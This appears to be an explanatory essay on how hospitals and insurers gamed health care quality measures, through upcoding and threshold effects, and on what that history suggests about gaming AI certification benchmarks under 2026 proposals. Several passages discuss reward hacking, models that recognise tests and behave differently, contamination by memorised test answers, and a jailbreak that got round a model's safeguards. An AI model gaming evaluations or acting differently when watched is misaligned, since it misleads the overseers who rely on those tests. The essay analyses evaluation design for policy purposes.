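# What decades of health care quality metric gaming predict for AI certification benchmarks

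## What is being compared, and who proposes to certify AI models?

A health care quality measure is a published statistic, such as a hospital's death rate or the share of patients a clinic sees in time, that a government or an insurer uses to rate or pay a health care organisation. The US government began publishing death rates for individual hospitals in the 1980s. Since then researchers have recorded, often in great detail, how hospitals, doctors, nursing homes and insurers responded to being scored. Some improved their care. Others, and sometimes the same ones, gamed the measure, which means they raised their score in ways that did not serve the measure's purpose. Gaming can be fraud, but much of it is legal.

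AI companies are also judged by published scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule for comparing models. The evaluator, whoever runs the test, gives each model the same few hundred or few thousand tasks (questions in virology, say, or programs with a security flaw to find) and counts the successes. For most of their history, benchmarks affected only reputation and sales. In the summer of 2026, the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for outside testing in which the results would have consequences. Under some of these plans, a model that fails cannot go on sale.

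The question is whether developers who face certification will game benchmarks as health care organisations gamed quality metrics, whether some already do, and which of the remedies that regulators tried in health care would work for AI. Health care offers evidence only by analogy. It shows how organisations behaved when their income or standing depended on figures they partly produced themselves, but not how a language model behaves. The analogy holds better for some kinds of gaming than for others.

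### From a patient's record to a star rating or a payment

Federal rules require nursing homes to assess every resident on admission and at least every three months after that, using a standard form with several hundred items. A nurse records on the form whether the resident has fallen since the last assessment and whether the fall caused a major injury. The home sends the form to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. CMS uses these forms to compute the share of long-stay residents who had a fall with a major injury. This share is a quality measure, and CMS converts it and about a dozen others into points, then converts the points into a rating of one to five stars.

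The home's overall rating also draws on state inspections and on staffing levels, which CMS takes from payroll records. The rating therefore combines problems recorded by state inspectors with falls recorded by the home's own employees. Families see it on a public website when they choose a home.

Some quality measures also affect how much providers or plans are paid, which is called pay for performance. CMS withholds 2 per cent of what Medicare pays nursing homes for short stays after hospital. It then returns a little over half of that money, giving more to homes that do well on measures such as how many patients had to go back to hospital.

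Records affect payment differently in Medicare Advantage, the US programme in which private plans receive a fixed monthly payment to cover people eligible for Medicare. A flat payment would make healthy members profitable and sick ones a loss, so CMS applies risk adjustment, correcting a payment or an outcome measure for how sick the patients are recorded to be. When a doctor notes a diagnosis, the plan submits it to CMS as a code. CMS sorts the codes into groups of conditions, each with a weight, and adds the weights to one for age and sex to get the member's risk score. An average member scores 1.0. CMS then multiplies the plan's base payment by the score. If the base were $1,000 a month, for example, a condition with a weight of 0.3 would bring the plan another $300 a month, or $3,600 a year. Scores reset each year, so the diagnosis must be recorded again for the extra payment to continue.

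CMS also gives Medicare Advantage plans star ratings, based on about 40 measures that include blood pressure control, cancer screening and member surveys. Plans with four stars or more earn a bonus, usually a 5 per cent increase in the ceiling CMS uses to set their payment.

To treat Medicare patients, the nursing home needs certification, which is separate from all of this. Certification is a formal finding, by a body other than the organisation or developer concerned, that stated criteria have been met. State inspectors do this for nursing homes. Hospitals can instead use a private accreditor such as the Joint Commission, which now also has a certificate for AI.

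### The plans to certify AI models

As of December 2026, no U.S. federal law requires an AI model to pass a test before release. There are several proposals, one bill, and a nominally voluntary review.

Benchmarks matter most in the plan that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The body would choose benchmarks and set thresholds on them. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would at first volunteer it for review up to 30 days before release. The review would use tests much like the benchmarks, covering cyberattack and biological capabilities, signs of deception,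 and attempts to get round safeguards. Once the assessment had proved itself, Frontier-class models would have to pass it before being deployed in the US market. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

Hassabis expects the tests to become less useful over time, so he wants the body to revise them, perhaps every quarter, and to drop benchmarks on which models have reached the ceiling. He would have developers help write the early tests, but he wants the body to eventually build its own and keep them from developers to prevent overfitting, in which a model does well on a particular test without having the general ability.

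Demis Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to see his proposed AI watchdog at work "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). That now looks unlikely. Within a week of his essay, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, according to the headline of The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September, the White House instead produced a new order and an accord with AI companies. The accord will include internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).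 The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argued for stricter rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wants the government to regulate powerful models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release based on their findings. Because the threshold is an amount of computing and not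 a score, a developer could not avoid the requirement by having its model do badly on a test.

OpenAI proposed an evaluator that cannot block deployment, in a policy document published eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) called Anthropic's plan, which lets the government block a release, a sharply different answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then called in the *Financial Times* on 1 July for an international forum under American leadership. It would set accepted standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The precedents he draws on include global aviation safety rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Heads of government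 had already discussed the idea with AI executives at the G7 summit in June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). It is still unclear how the forum would enforce its standards, since inspectors cannot physically examine a model as they can an aircraft or an enrichment plant.

All three men want outsiders to test the most capable models before public release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out that they disagree about who should make the final decision. It also noted critics' worry that, under all three plans, start-ups would lack the lawyers and security teams that certification requires and that big companies already employ.

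The leading idea in Congress is the independent verification organisation. Fathom, the non-profit group that promotes the idea, explains in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the government would set standards for outcomes, licensed private organisations would compete to verify whether AI systems meet them, and developers would opt in to gain a trusted signal and some legal clarity. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included such organisations in a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would make independent audits compulsory, and OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs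 measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Under the bill, the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order. But neither the draft nor the bill requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked, according to Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way. Developers would also pay their own verifiers, an arrangement with a long history in health care. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

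The US government already reviews models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyberattack capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out treating any of this as a mandatory licence.

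The threshold is also secret, and developers learn it only "as appropriate", The Next Web reported. The framework that grew out of the order is unclassified, but the White House has kept it private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to people who attended briefings, the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has since declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit group that had sued for them and reached an agreement in September.

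How voluntary the review is remains in dispute. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, and had told officials who, as Sexton points out, had taken no part in earlier evaluations. Anthropic negotiated for two and a half weeks to get its models back on the market. Hoping to avoid a similar suspension, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners, then released it to the public after testing with the Commerce Department. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the outcome a de facto licensing system. The Commerce Department's testing centre had a budget of $15 million in August, which Sexton considers too small for systematic work. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's nominally independent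 staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The European Union has gone further in law. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not certify models before release, but developers of the most capable ones must test their own models.

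All of these schemes need tests that measure the right thing, and specialists doubt that such tests exist yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy add that results carry uncertainty that nobody reports, and that a certificate issued at one moment no longer holds once the system changes. Nguyen was previously an AI adviser at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The three would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a particular model's score.

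### Three uses of a score

A score can be used for public comparison, for payment or market access, or for legal permission, and the pressure to game it differs by use.

The nursing home's stars let the public compare homes, and tables of benchmark results do the same for AI models. A slightly better score brings some reputation and some customers, so there is an incentive to raise the score at every point on the scale. Little deters a developer from presenting its results too favorably, because no one is legally responsible for a model's place in a table.

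When payment depends on a rating, some points on the scale are worth more than others. A Medicare Advantage plan gets a bonus at four stars but not at three and a half, so moving from three and a half to four is worth far more than moving from three to three and a half. AI has no public payer that works like this, but buyers can produce much the same effect. According to PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026), banks and other regulated companies could come to treat the US government's review as a seal of inspection. If they do, a voluntary test will decide who can sell to banks.

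When a model must pass a benchmark before it can legally be sold, a developer whose model falls just short loses the whole market until it passes, but gains nothing from scoring well above the cut-off. One would therefore expect a threshold effect, in which results cluster just on the passing side of a published cut-off. However, cheating on a legal requirement can bring penalties that cheating on a public ranking does not.

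Developers can also gain from a low score, because the frontier label brings a review and later perhaps a refusal. A developer in a hurry therefore has a reason to want its model to score just below the threshold. Hassabis thinks developers will want the label, which he called "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset", and some surely will. Medicare Advantage plans already have incentives in both directions, since they earn more when their members look sick in the risk score and more when the same members look well in the star ratings. AI developers' incentives may change over time, because under Hassabis's plan the assessment begins as a voluntary review and ends as a condition of sale. Their behavior in the voluntary years may then be a poor guide to what they do once a failed test keeps a model off the market.

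## Why do fixed, published measures get gamed?

In the 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. They chose measures of money that had moved closely with inflation, but in most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became a target, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts. The British economist Charles Goodhart generalized this in 1975 into what is now known as Goodhart's law, which holds that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it more simply in 1997, writing that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" when it becomes a target.

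The regularity can collapse because people respond to being measured. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, explains that people change their conduct once they know that someone will use their data to control them. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives a classroom example. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions they ask. Students then ask more questions, including some that disrupt the lesson, and the count no longer shows who is learning.

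A measure can also fail when nobody is gaming it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional failure can occur whenever a measure correlates imperfectly with the goal. The hospital with this year's lowest death rate is probably good, but it was probably lucky too, and its rate will tend to rise next year. Extremal failure occurs when a measure moves outside the range where people had checked it. Taller people are better at basketball, for example, but Manheim notes that very tall people tend to be less well coordinated than moderately tall ones. Causal failure occurs when someone raises something that accompanies the goal but doesn't produce it, like the students' questions. Adversarial failure occurs when someone with other aims exploits the measure.

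Extremal failure may matter as much for AI as gaming does. *Embedded Agency* warns that a measure can show no problems under weak optimisation, then fail abruptly under strong optimisation. A benchmark that separates safer from less safe models today may stop doing so for much stronger models, even if every developer is honest.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists have a model that helps a regulator judge how badly a measure will fail and whether it is still worth using, which Goodhart's law does not do. In this model, a principal (such as an insurer) wants work done and an agent (such as a hospital) does it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an agent with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected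 teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the tests.

In the model, the agent decides once how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost C that depends on all the efforts together. The principal receives a benefit B from this work but sees only signals of it, such as test scores, which contain random error. The principal pays a fixed wage plus a rate α for each point on the signal. The agent adds effort to the measured task until the personal cost of one more unit equals the extra pay it brings. The principal anticipates this and chooses the α that maximizes B after subtracting C and an amount for the agent's dislike of uncertain income.

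With a single task, the best reward rate is α = B₁/(1 + rC₁₁σ²), where B₁ is the value of one more unit of effort, r is the agent's aversion to risk, C₁₁ is how quickly extra effort becomes harder, and σ² is the variance of the random error in the measure. The reward should therefore be weaker when the measure is noisier.

Adding a second task that nobody can measure changes the numerator from B₁ to B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂ (the denominator also changes, but this matters less). The amount subtracted is the value of the unmeasured work the agent gives up to do one more unit of measured work. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, the best reward for test scores shrinks and can become negative. C₁₂ is negative when doing one task makes the other easier. For example, a teacher whose students read well may find it easier to teach them to argue, and then the reward for reading scores should be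 higher than if the tasks were unrelated. A quality measure can therefore help or harm the care it leaves out, depending on whether the measured work makes that care easier or competes with it for time.

It is sometimes best to pay no bonus at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder remodelling a house. The homeowner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but cannot measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, draws all of the builder's attention to speed, so a fixed fee is better. This result assumes that the builder can move attention freely between the tasks and will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The second assumption holds for most doctors and nurses, but the first is an exaggeration for a hospital, where a surgeon's hours and a billing clerk's are not interchangeable,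 so a hospital bonus would probably distort care less than the example suggests.

In the cases so far, the agent does real work, though not always the most valuable work. An agent can also manipulate the measure itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed her geography students answers to the state's basic skills tests to improve her own performance rating. The AI counterpart is contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training material, though this can happen by accident. According to a footnote to Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if manipulating the measure uses up resources, the principal should set the reward by weighing that waste against the real work the reward encourages.

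### A worked example: care and documentation

Suppose an insurer pays a clinic according to a score. The clinic can raise the score by giving more care, q, or by writing more in its records, d. Both are measured as increases over what the clinic would choose without a reward, and the extra documentation does nothing for patients. Together they cost the clinic (4q² + d²)/2, so a given amount of care costs four times as much as the same amount of documentation. The score is q + d, and the reward is v times the score.

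The clinic chooses q and d to maximize v(q + d) − (4q² + d²)/2. One more unit of care brings in v and costs 4q, so the clinic stops at q = v/4. One more unit of documentation brings in v and costs d, so it stops at d = v. The score rises by 1.25v, and 80 per cent of the rise comes from documentation. A larger reward v increases both care and documentation, but that percentage stays the same.

How large should v be? Say that each unit of care is worth 1 to patients. The reward itself only moves money from the insurer to the clinic, so it drops out of the total. What remains is the care minus the cost of all the effort:

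v/4 − (v²/4 + v²)/2 = v/4 − 5v²/8

The total is largest at v = 0.2, falls to zero at v = 0.4, and is −0.375 at v = 1. An insurer that paid the full value of care for each point on the score would therefore do more harm than one that paid no reward. If the clinic could not raise its score through documentation, the total would be v/4 − v²/8, which is largest at v = 1.

Now suppose an auditor checks the records against the patients, which raises the cost of documentation from d²/2 to 4d²/2 and makes it as costly as care. The best v is then 0.5.

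| | Best reward v | Extra care q | Extra documentation d | Care as a share of the rise in score | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.025 |
| Audit | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 50% | 0.0625 |
| Documentation cannot change the score | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 100% | 0.125 |

In each row, the best reward equals the share of the rise in score that comes from real care. For the best reward to reach 0.9, documentation would have to cost nine times as much as care. The audit is worth having only if it costs less than 0.0375, the amount it adds to the net gain. The numbers are invented and the cost functions are chosen for easy arithmetic, but in general the difficulty of faking a measure limits how much can safely depend on it.

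An insurer that finds its measure easy to fake can reduce the bonus, but a regulator that bars AI models that fail certification from the market cannot easily lower the stakes. It has to make faking harder or riskier through audits, penalties or better tests.

Faking can also become easier over time. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) studies machine-learning contests in which contestants divide their effort between creative work that the organisers value and mechanical work that inflates the score. AI has made the mechanical work easy. If new software halved the clinic's cost of documentation, the best reward without an audit would fall from 0.2 to about 0.11.

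In the example, the score is only an incentive, but regulators also use scores as information. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that data become less informative the more strongly decisions depend on them, because people then manipulate the data more. It concludes that a decision-maker should commit in advance to giving the data less weight than they seem to deserve. Without that commitment, the decision-maker will be tempted to use the scores fully once they arrive, and people who expect this will manipulate them as much as before.

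Goodhart returned to the problem almost fifty years after stating his law, in *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). Hennessy and Goodhart consider someone who fits a prediction formula to clean data, knowing that the people it is later applied to will manipulate their answers. For some kinds of manipulation cost, they find a formula that withstands this by judging each candidate on how the data would look after people had responded to it. But this method requires knowing what manipulation costs, and a regulator of hospitals or AI companies will usually have only a rough idea.

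### Three distortions and four kinds of manager

Bevan and Hood studied the star ratings that the English government began publishing for health care organisations in 2001, and considered whether targets could be made harder to game without abolishing them. They based their account of what goes wrong with targets on the Soviet Union's experience of running its factories on production targets for some sixty years.

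Ratchet effects occur when an authority bases next year's target on this year's result, which gives a manager who expects to stay in the job a reason not to do too well. According to the economist Alec Nove, a wise Soviet director would exceed the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25. Threshold effects occur when results crowd around the target, because organisations that miss it try to reach it and those that beat it can let their performance slip. If the target is to treat patients within six months, a hospital that used to treat them within two months gains nothing from continuing to do so. Output distortions occur when organisations neglect whatever the target leaves out, which in Soviet factories was often the quality of the goods.

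Ratchet and threshold effects are hard to avoid at the same time. A target based on each organisation's own past results gives good performers something to aim for, but punishes their success with a harder target. A single target for everyone removes that punishment but brings back crowding at the threshold. A standards body for AI that regularly revised its tests, as Hassabis proposes, would have the same difficulty. If it raised the safety pass mark to the best model's latest score, a developer might hold back, unless a high score was worth more in sales than an easier test next time. If it left the pass mark alone, developers could stop improving once they reached it.

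The amount of gaming also depends on who is being measured. Bevan and Hood distinguish four types. "Saints" report their own failures. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to bad runs in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the operations itself. "Honest triers" neither volunteer their failures nor disguise them. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the authority's goals but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. For example, during the 2005 election campaign, a voter told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that many patients could not book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead because family doctors had a target of seeing patients within that time. "Rational maniacs" do not share the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. Bevan and Hood's example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients and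 seemed able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion.

A system of targets can work if most managers are saints or honest triers, or if the measures cover so much of what matters that gaming does little damage. But the mix of managers can change, because some honest managers start gaming the targets when they see others do better that way. Bevan and Hood compare this to Gresham's law, under which bad money drives out good. If an AI developer published every dangerous behaviour it found in its own model and lost its certificate as a result, its competitors would have the same reason to start gaming.

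An authority that does not know which types of organisation it is dealing with cannot tell why a target was reported as met. Performance may be good throughout, or good only where the authority measures it. The organisation may also have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or missed it and altered the data. An evaluator has the same problem when a model passes the tests. The model may be safe, or its developer may have neglected risks the tests don't cover, trained it to refuse little beyond questions that resemble the test questions, or reported the results dishonestly. The score is the same in each case, so the evaluator needs other evidence.

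### The model applied to AI benchmarks

In AI, the agent can be either the developer or the trained system. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat the system as the agent. They assume that the quality of its work has many dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that training makes the system respond at least partly to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited. They prove that such a system will put too little effort into the dimensions the evaluation omits, and that this result is structural rather than a bug engineers can fix.

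Much of that conclusion is built into the assumptions. If a system is trained on a score that omits something, we should expect some neglect of it, and the practical question is how much. In their model, the amount depends on how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the system's behaviour. They would estimate this by comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation. That is difficult if the system can recognise tests and the experimenters cannot be sure it treats a situation as real.

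Their argument about tools is more informative. A system with ten tools has 45 possible pairs of tools, and one with a hundred has 4,950. Many pairs can go wrong in ways that neither tool does alone. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of behaviour that the tests cover shrinks towards zero. A test suite that was thorough for a chatbot may therefore cover little of what an agent built on the same model can do.

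Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, take the developer as the agent. Most benchmarks count every test item equally. Haupt and colleagues ask what weights a benchmark's designer should publish instead, given that a lab will direct its work towards them. The lab can spend money on pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text), on supervised fine-tuning with example answers, or on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good attempts. Each raises some items more than others. The lab picks the combination that gives the best score for its cost, allowing for the risk that a training run disappoints. The best weights for society are then:

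v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

Here w is the value to society of a better result on each item, and M is how far the lab's spending moves the items, including how much the same work improves several at once. Σ is the random variation in results, and r is the lab's aversion to risk. The designer should start from each item's social value and reduce its weight if the result varies a lot by chance compared with how easily work improves it. With one item, the formula becomes v* = xw/(x + rs), where x is how easily the item improves and s is its noise. Without noise, the designer could set the weights equal to the social values, however hard or easy the items were to improve.

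Haupt and colleagues then audited existing items from OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice benchmarks in general knowledge, common sense, science and mathematics. They measured social value using a survey in which 1,500 workers had rated how much they wanted AI to take over or assist with their tasks, and used a language model to match test items to kinds of work. On the survey's automation ratings, only 6 per cent of the weight of these matches fell on activities where workers welcomed AI as both a replacement and an assistant. Between 27 and 29 per cent fell on activities where they wanted little or no AI. Each of the 52 mathematics items in the comparison was worse on both counts than at least one general-knowledge item.

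They estimated costs on small models with 4 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve half of the items, reinforcement learning a third, and pretraining only 14 per cent. The items cheapest to improve by pretraining cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those cheapest to improve by fine-tuning. Weighting all items equally would therefore push a lab towards whatever fine-tuning can fix. They also found that the noisiest items came disproportionately from benchmarks such as HellaSwag, whose wrong answers were designed to look plausible to weak models. Even after they corrected for difficulty, HellaSwag was about three times as noisy as MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge.

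These findings are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to particular test items. The models were several orders of magnitude smaller than today's leading ones, and the noise estimates came from a different and still smaller family. The fine-tuning data consisted of mathematics problems, so it is odd that one of the easily improved items is about dog tricks. That item's rank for ease of improvement could be anywhere from 194th to 13,373rd out of about 15,000. Haupt and colleagues also don't calculate the best weights, because that would require choosing a value for r and deciding whose welfare counts. A certifier would need a different w in any case, because workers' preferences about automation don't measure the harm from a model that helps someone build a weapon.

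The model also leaves out much of what Bevan and Hood describe. It has only one round, so there is no ratchet effect, and a developer cannot train on last year's questions. The reward rises smoothly with the score, so there is no cut-off for results to cluster around. An extension covers two competing labs, where the winner takes a larger prize. It keeps the same general formula but replaces r with a number that can be negative. If the prize for winning is large enough to make that number negative, the designer should give more weight to noisy items, because the uncertainty discourages labs from overspending on the race.

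The most important omission from this model is cheating. The model assumes that society values the item scores themselves, so a lab whose AI memorised the answers would count as having improved it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's footnote suggests a repair. They observe that one can choose the cost of manipulation so that the best reward is the same as it would be with random error. For example, with x = 1/4, w = 1 and rs = 1, the formula for one item gives a best weight of 0.2, the same as for the clinic without an audit. An item that is easy to fake should therefore lose weight, just as a noisy one does. To use this, a benchmark designer would have to estimate the cost of manipulation for each item, which Haupt and colleagues did not measure.

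## How did upcoding work, and what is its counterpart in AI?

Upcoding means recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than the patient's condition or ordinary practice warrants, to raise a payment or the patient's expected risk. It is the real-world version of the clinic that raised its score by writing more in its records. Economists have measured upcoding for over twenty years.

### What one more diagnosis is worth

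In the illustration at the start, a Medicare Advantage plan earns an extra $300 a month for recording a condition, whether or not anyone treats the patient. The plan breaks even if treatment costs $300 a month, but it keeps all $3,600 a year if the condition is mild, long past or absent. Suppose the plan has 100,000 members and pays reviewers $50 per member to search medical records for conditions that doctors left off the claims. If the reviewers find one such condition in one in ten members, the plan spends $5 million and receives $36 million without changing anyone's care.

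Plans that don't do this lose business to plans that do. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the annual report of the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment, compares three invented plans covering the same members at the same expected cost of $900 a month. Plans A and Z give these members an average risk score of 0.97, and Plan B, which records more diagnoses, gives them 1.03. As a result, Plan A has $15 a month per member for extra benefits such as dental care, while Plan B has $52. Plan Z has $49, less than Plan B, even though Plan Z has the top quality rating of five stars and Plan B has three and a half.

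Recording more illness can also make a hospital's death rate look better. To compare hospitals fairly, a regulator divides actual deaths by the number a formula predicts from the patients' ages and recorded diagnoses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40 of a hospital's 1,000 heart patients die and the formula predicts 40 deaths, which makes the hospital average. The hospital then hires coders who record every patient's kidney disease and malnutrition, and the prediction rises to 50. With the same 40 deaths, the hospital now appears to lose 20 per cent fewer patients than expected. The regulator can't tell from the ratio whether the hospital used to record too little or now records too much.

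### Hospital bills in the 1980s and 1990s

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed price per admission, based on the diagnosis-related group (DRG) the hospital assigns to the patient. Pneumonia and respiratory infections are in different groups, although doctors often find them hard to tell apart, and in the 1990s a respiratory infection paid about $2,000 more. *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?* (Silverman and Skinner, 2001) tracked the share of these patients whom hospitals put in the most expensive group. Between 1989 and 1996, that share rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed non-profit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit status.

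Worse infections probably don't explain the rise, because the share dropped significantly after 1996, when hospitals faced lawsuits and bad publicity, neither of which would have made infections milder. Some of the 10-point rise at non-profit hospitals may have come from better record-keeping. But Silverman and Skinner also found some evidence that non-profit hospitals in heavily for-profit markets upcoded almost as much as their competitors, as one would expect from Bevan and Hood's comparison with Gresham's law.

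*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) had a cleaner test, because the price of a diagnosis changed for a reason unrelated to the cost of treating it. Until 1988, about 40 per cent of DRG codes came in pairs, according to NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements*. One code covered patients who were at least 70 or had complications, and the other covered younger patients without complications. Medicare dropped the age rule and recalculated its prices after analysts found that patients without complications cost about the same at any age. The top code in each pair then covered only patients with complications, so its price rose relative to the bottom code's. Prices changed substantially for 43 per cent of Medicare admissions without any change in how sick the patients were.

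Hospitals responded mainly by moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with those diagnoses, and they did not give those patients more intensive or better care. The response was therefore almost entirely a change in documentation, which is worse than in the clinic example, where a fifth of the rise in the score came from care. For-profit hospitals again responded most strongly. An earlier version of *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* estimated the extra payments at $330 million to $425 million a year.

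Upcoding has continued since those lawsuits. The review *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior* describes a study by Crespin and colleagues of about 37.9 million discharges in five US states. They attributed up to two-thirds of the growth in the most severe category to coding, at a cost of about $14.6 billion in 2019.

### How much does coding add to Medicare Advantage payments?

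Private plans are harder to study because their members may differ from the people who stay in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for each service and most payments don't depend on the diagnosis. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, addressed this problem by using data on whole counties. They found that a county's average risk score rose when people moved from traditional Medicare to private plans, even though such moves don't make the county's older population sicker. They estimated that the same person generates a risk score 6 to 16 per cent higher in a private plan than in traditional Medicare, and that the gap is wider where the insurer and the doctors belong to the same company. For a 7 per cent rise to reflect real illness, 43 per cent of all members would have to become diabetic, or 12 per cent would have to develop Parkinson's disease, according to UT Austin's *Upcoding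 Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion Annually*.

MedPAC makes its own estimate every year. It predicts what private-plan members would score if they had the same illnesses, on average, as people in traditional Medicare of the same age and sex, with the same eligibility for Medicaid (the public insurance for people on low incomes) and the same likelihood of living in an institution. It attributes any excess to coding. For 2026 it projects an excess of about 10 per cent. By law, CMS cuts all plans' risk scores by at least 5.9 per cent to allow for heavier coding, which leaves about 4 per cent, or $22 billion. (A larger overpayment comes from favourable selection, in which people who cost less than their risk scores predict tend to join private plans.)

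The uniform cut left about half of the organisations, with 16 per cent of the members, underpaid in 2024 because they coded so lightly, while eight organisations coded more than 20 per cent above traditional Medicare. UnitedHealth Group alone received 42 per cent of the $33 billion that heavier coding added to payments in 2021, according to a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* reported by AJMC (2025).

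Insurers dispute MedPAC's figures, and early in 2026 they seemed to gain official support. *An updated analysis of coding pattern differences in Medicare advantage*, by four CMS officials (Albanese, Aramanda, Brooks and Klomp), estimated that the overpayment left after the cut was only 1.5 to 2 per cent. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, compared this with MedPAC's previous estimate of 10 per cent and concluded that MedPAC's method had "major flaws".

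But the officials had used MedPAC's method. *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (Health Affairs Forefront, 2026), co-written by a former vice chair of MedPAC, points out that they also got 10 per cent when they applied it to 2022 under the payment model then in force. The lower figure estimates how much plans would have been overpaid in 2022 if CMS had already been using the model it began phasing in two years later, which ignores about 2,000 easily inflated codes. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the year and payment model behind each estimate.

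| Year | Payment model | Estimate by | Overpayment from coding, after the cut |
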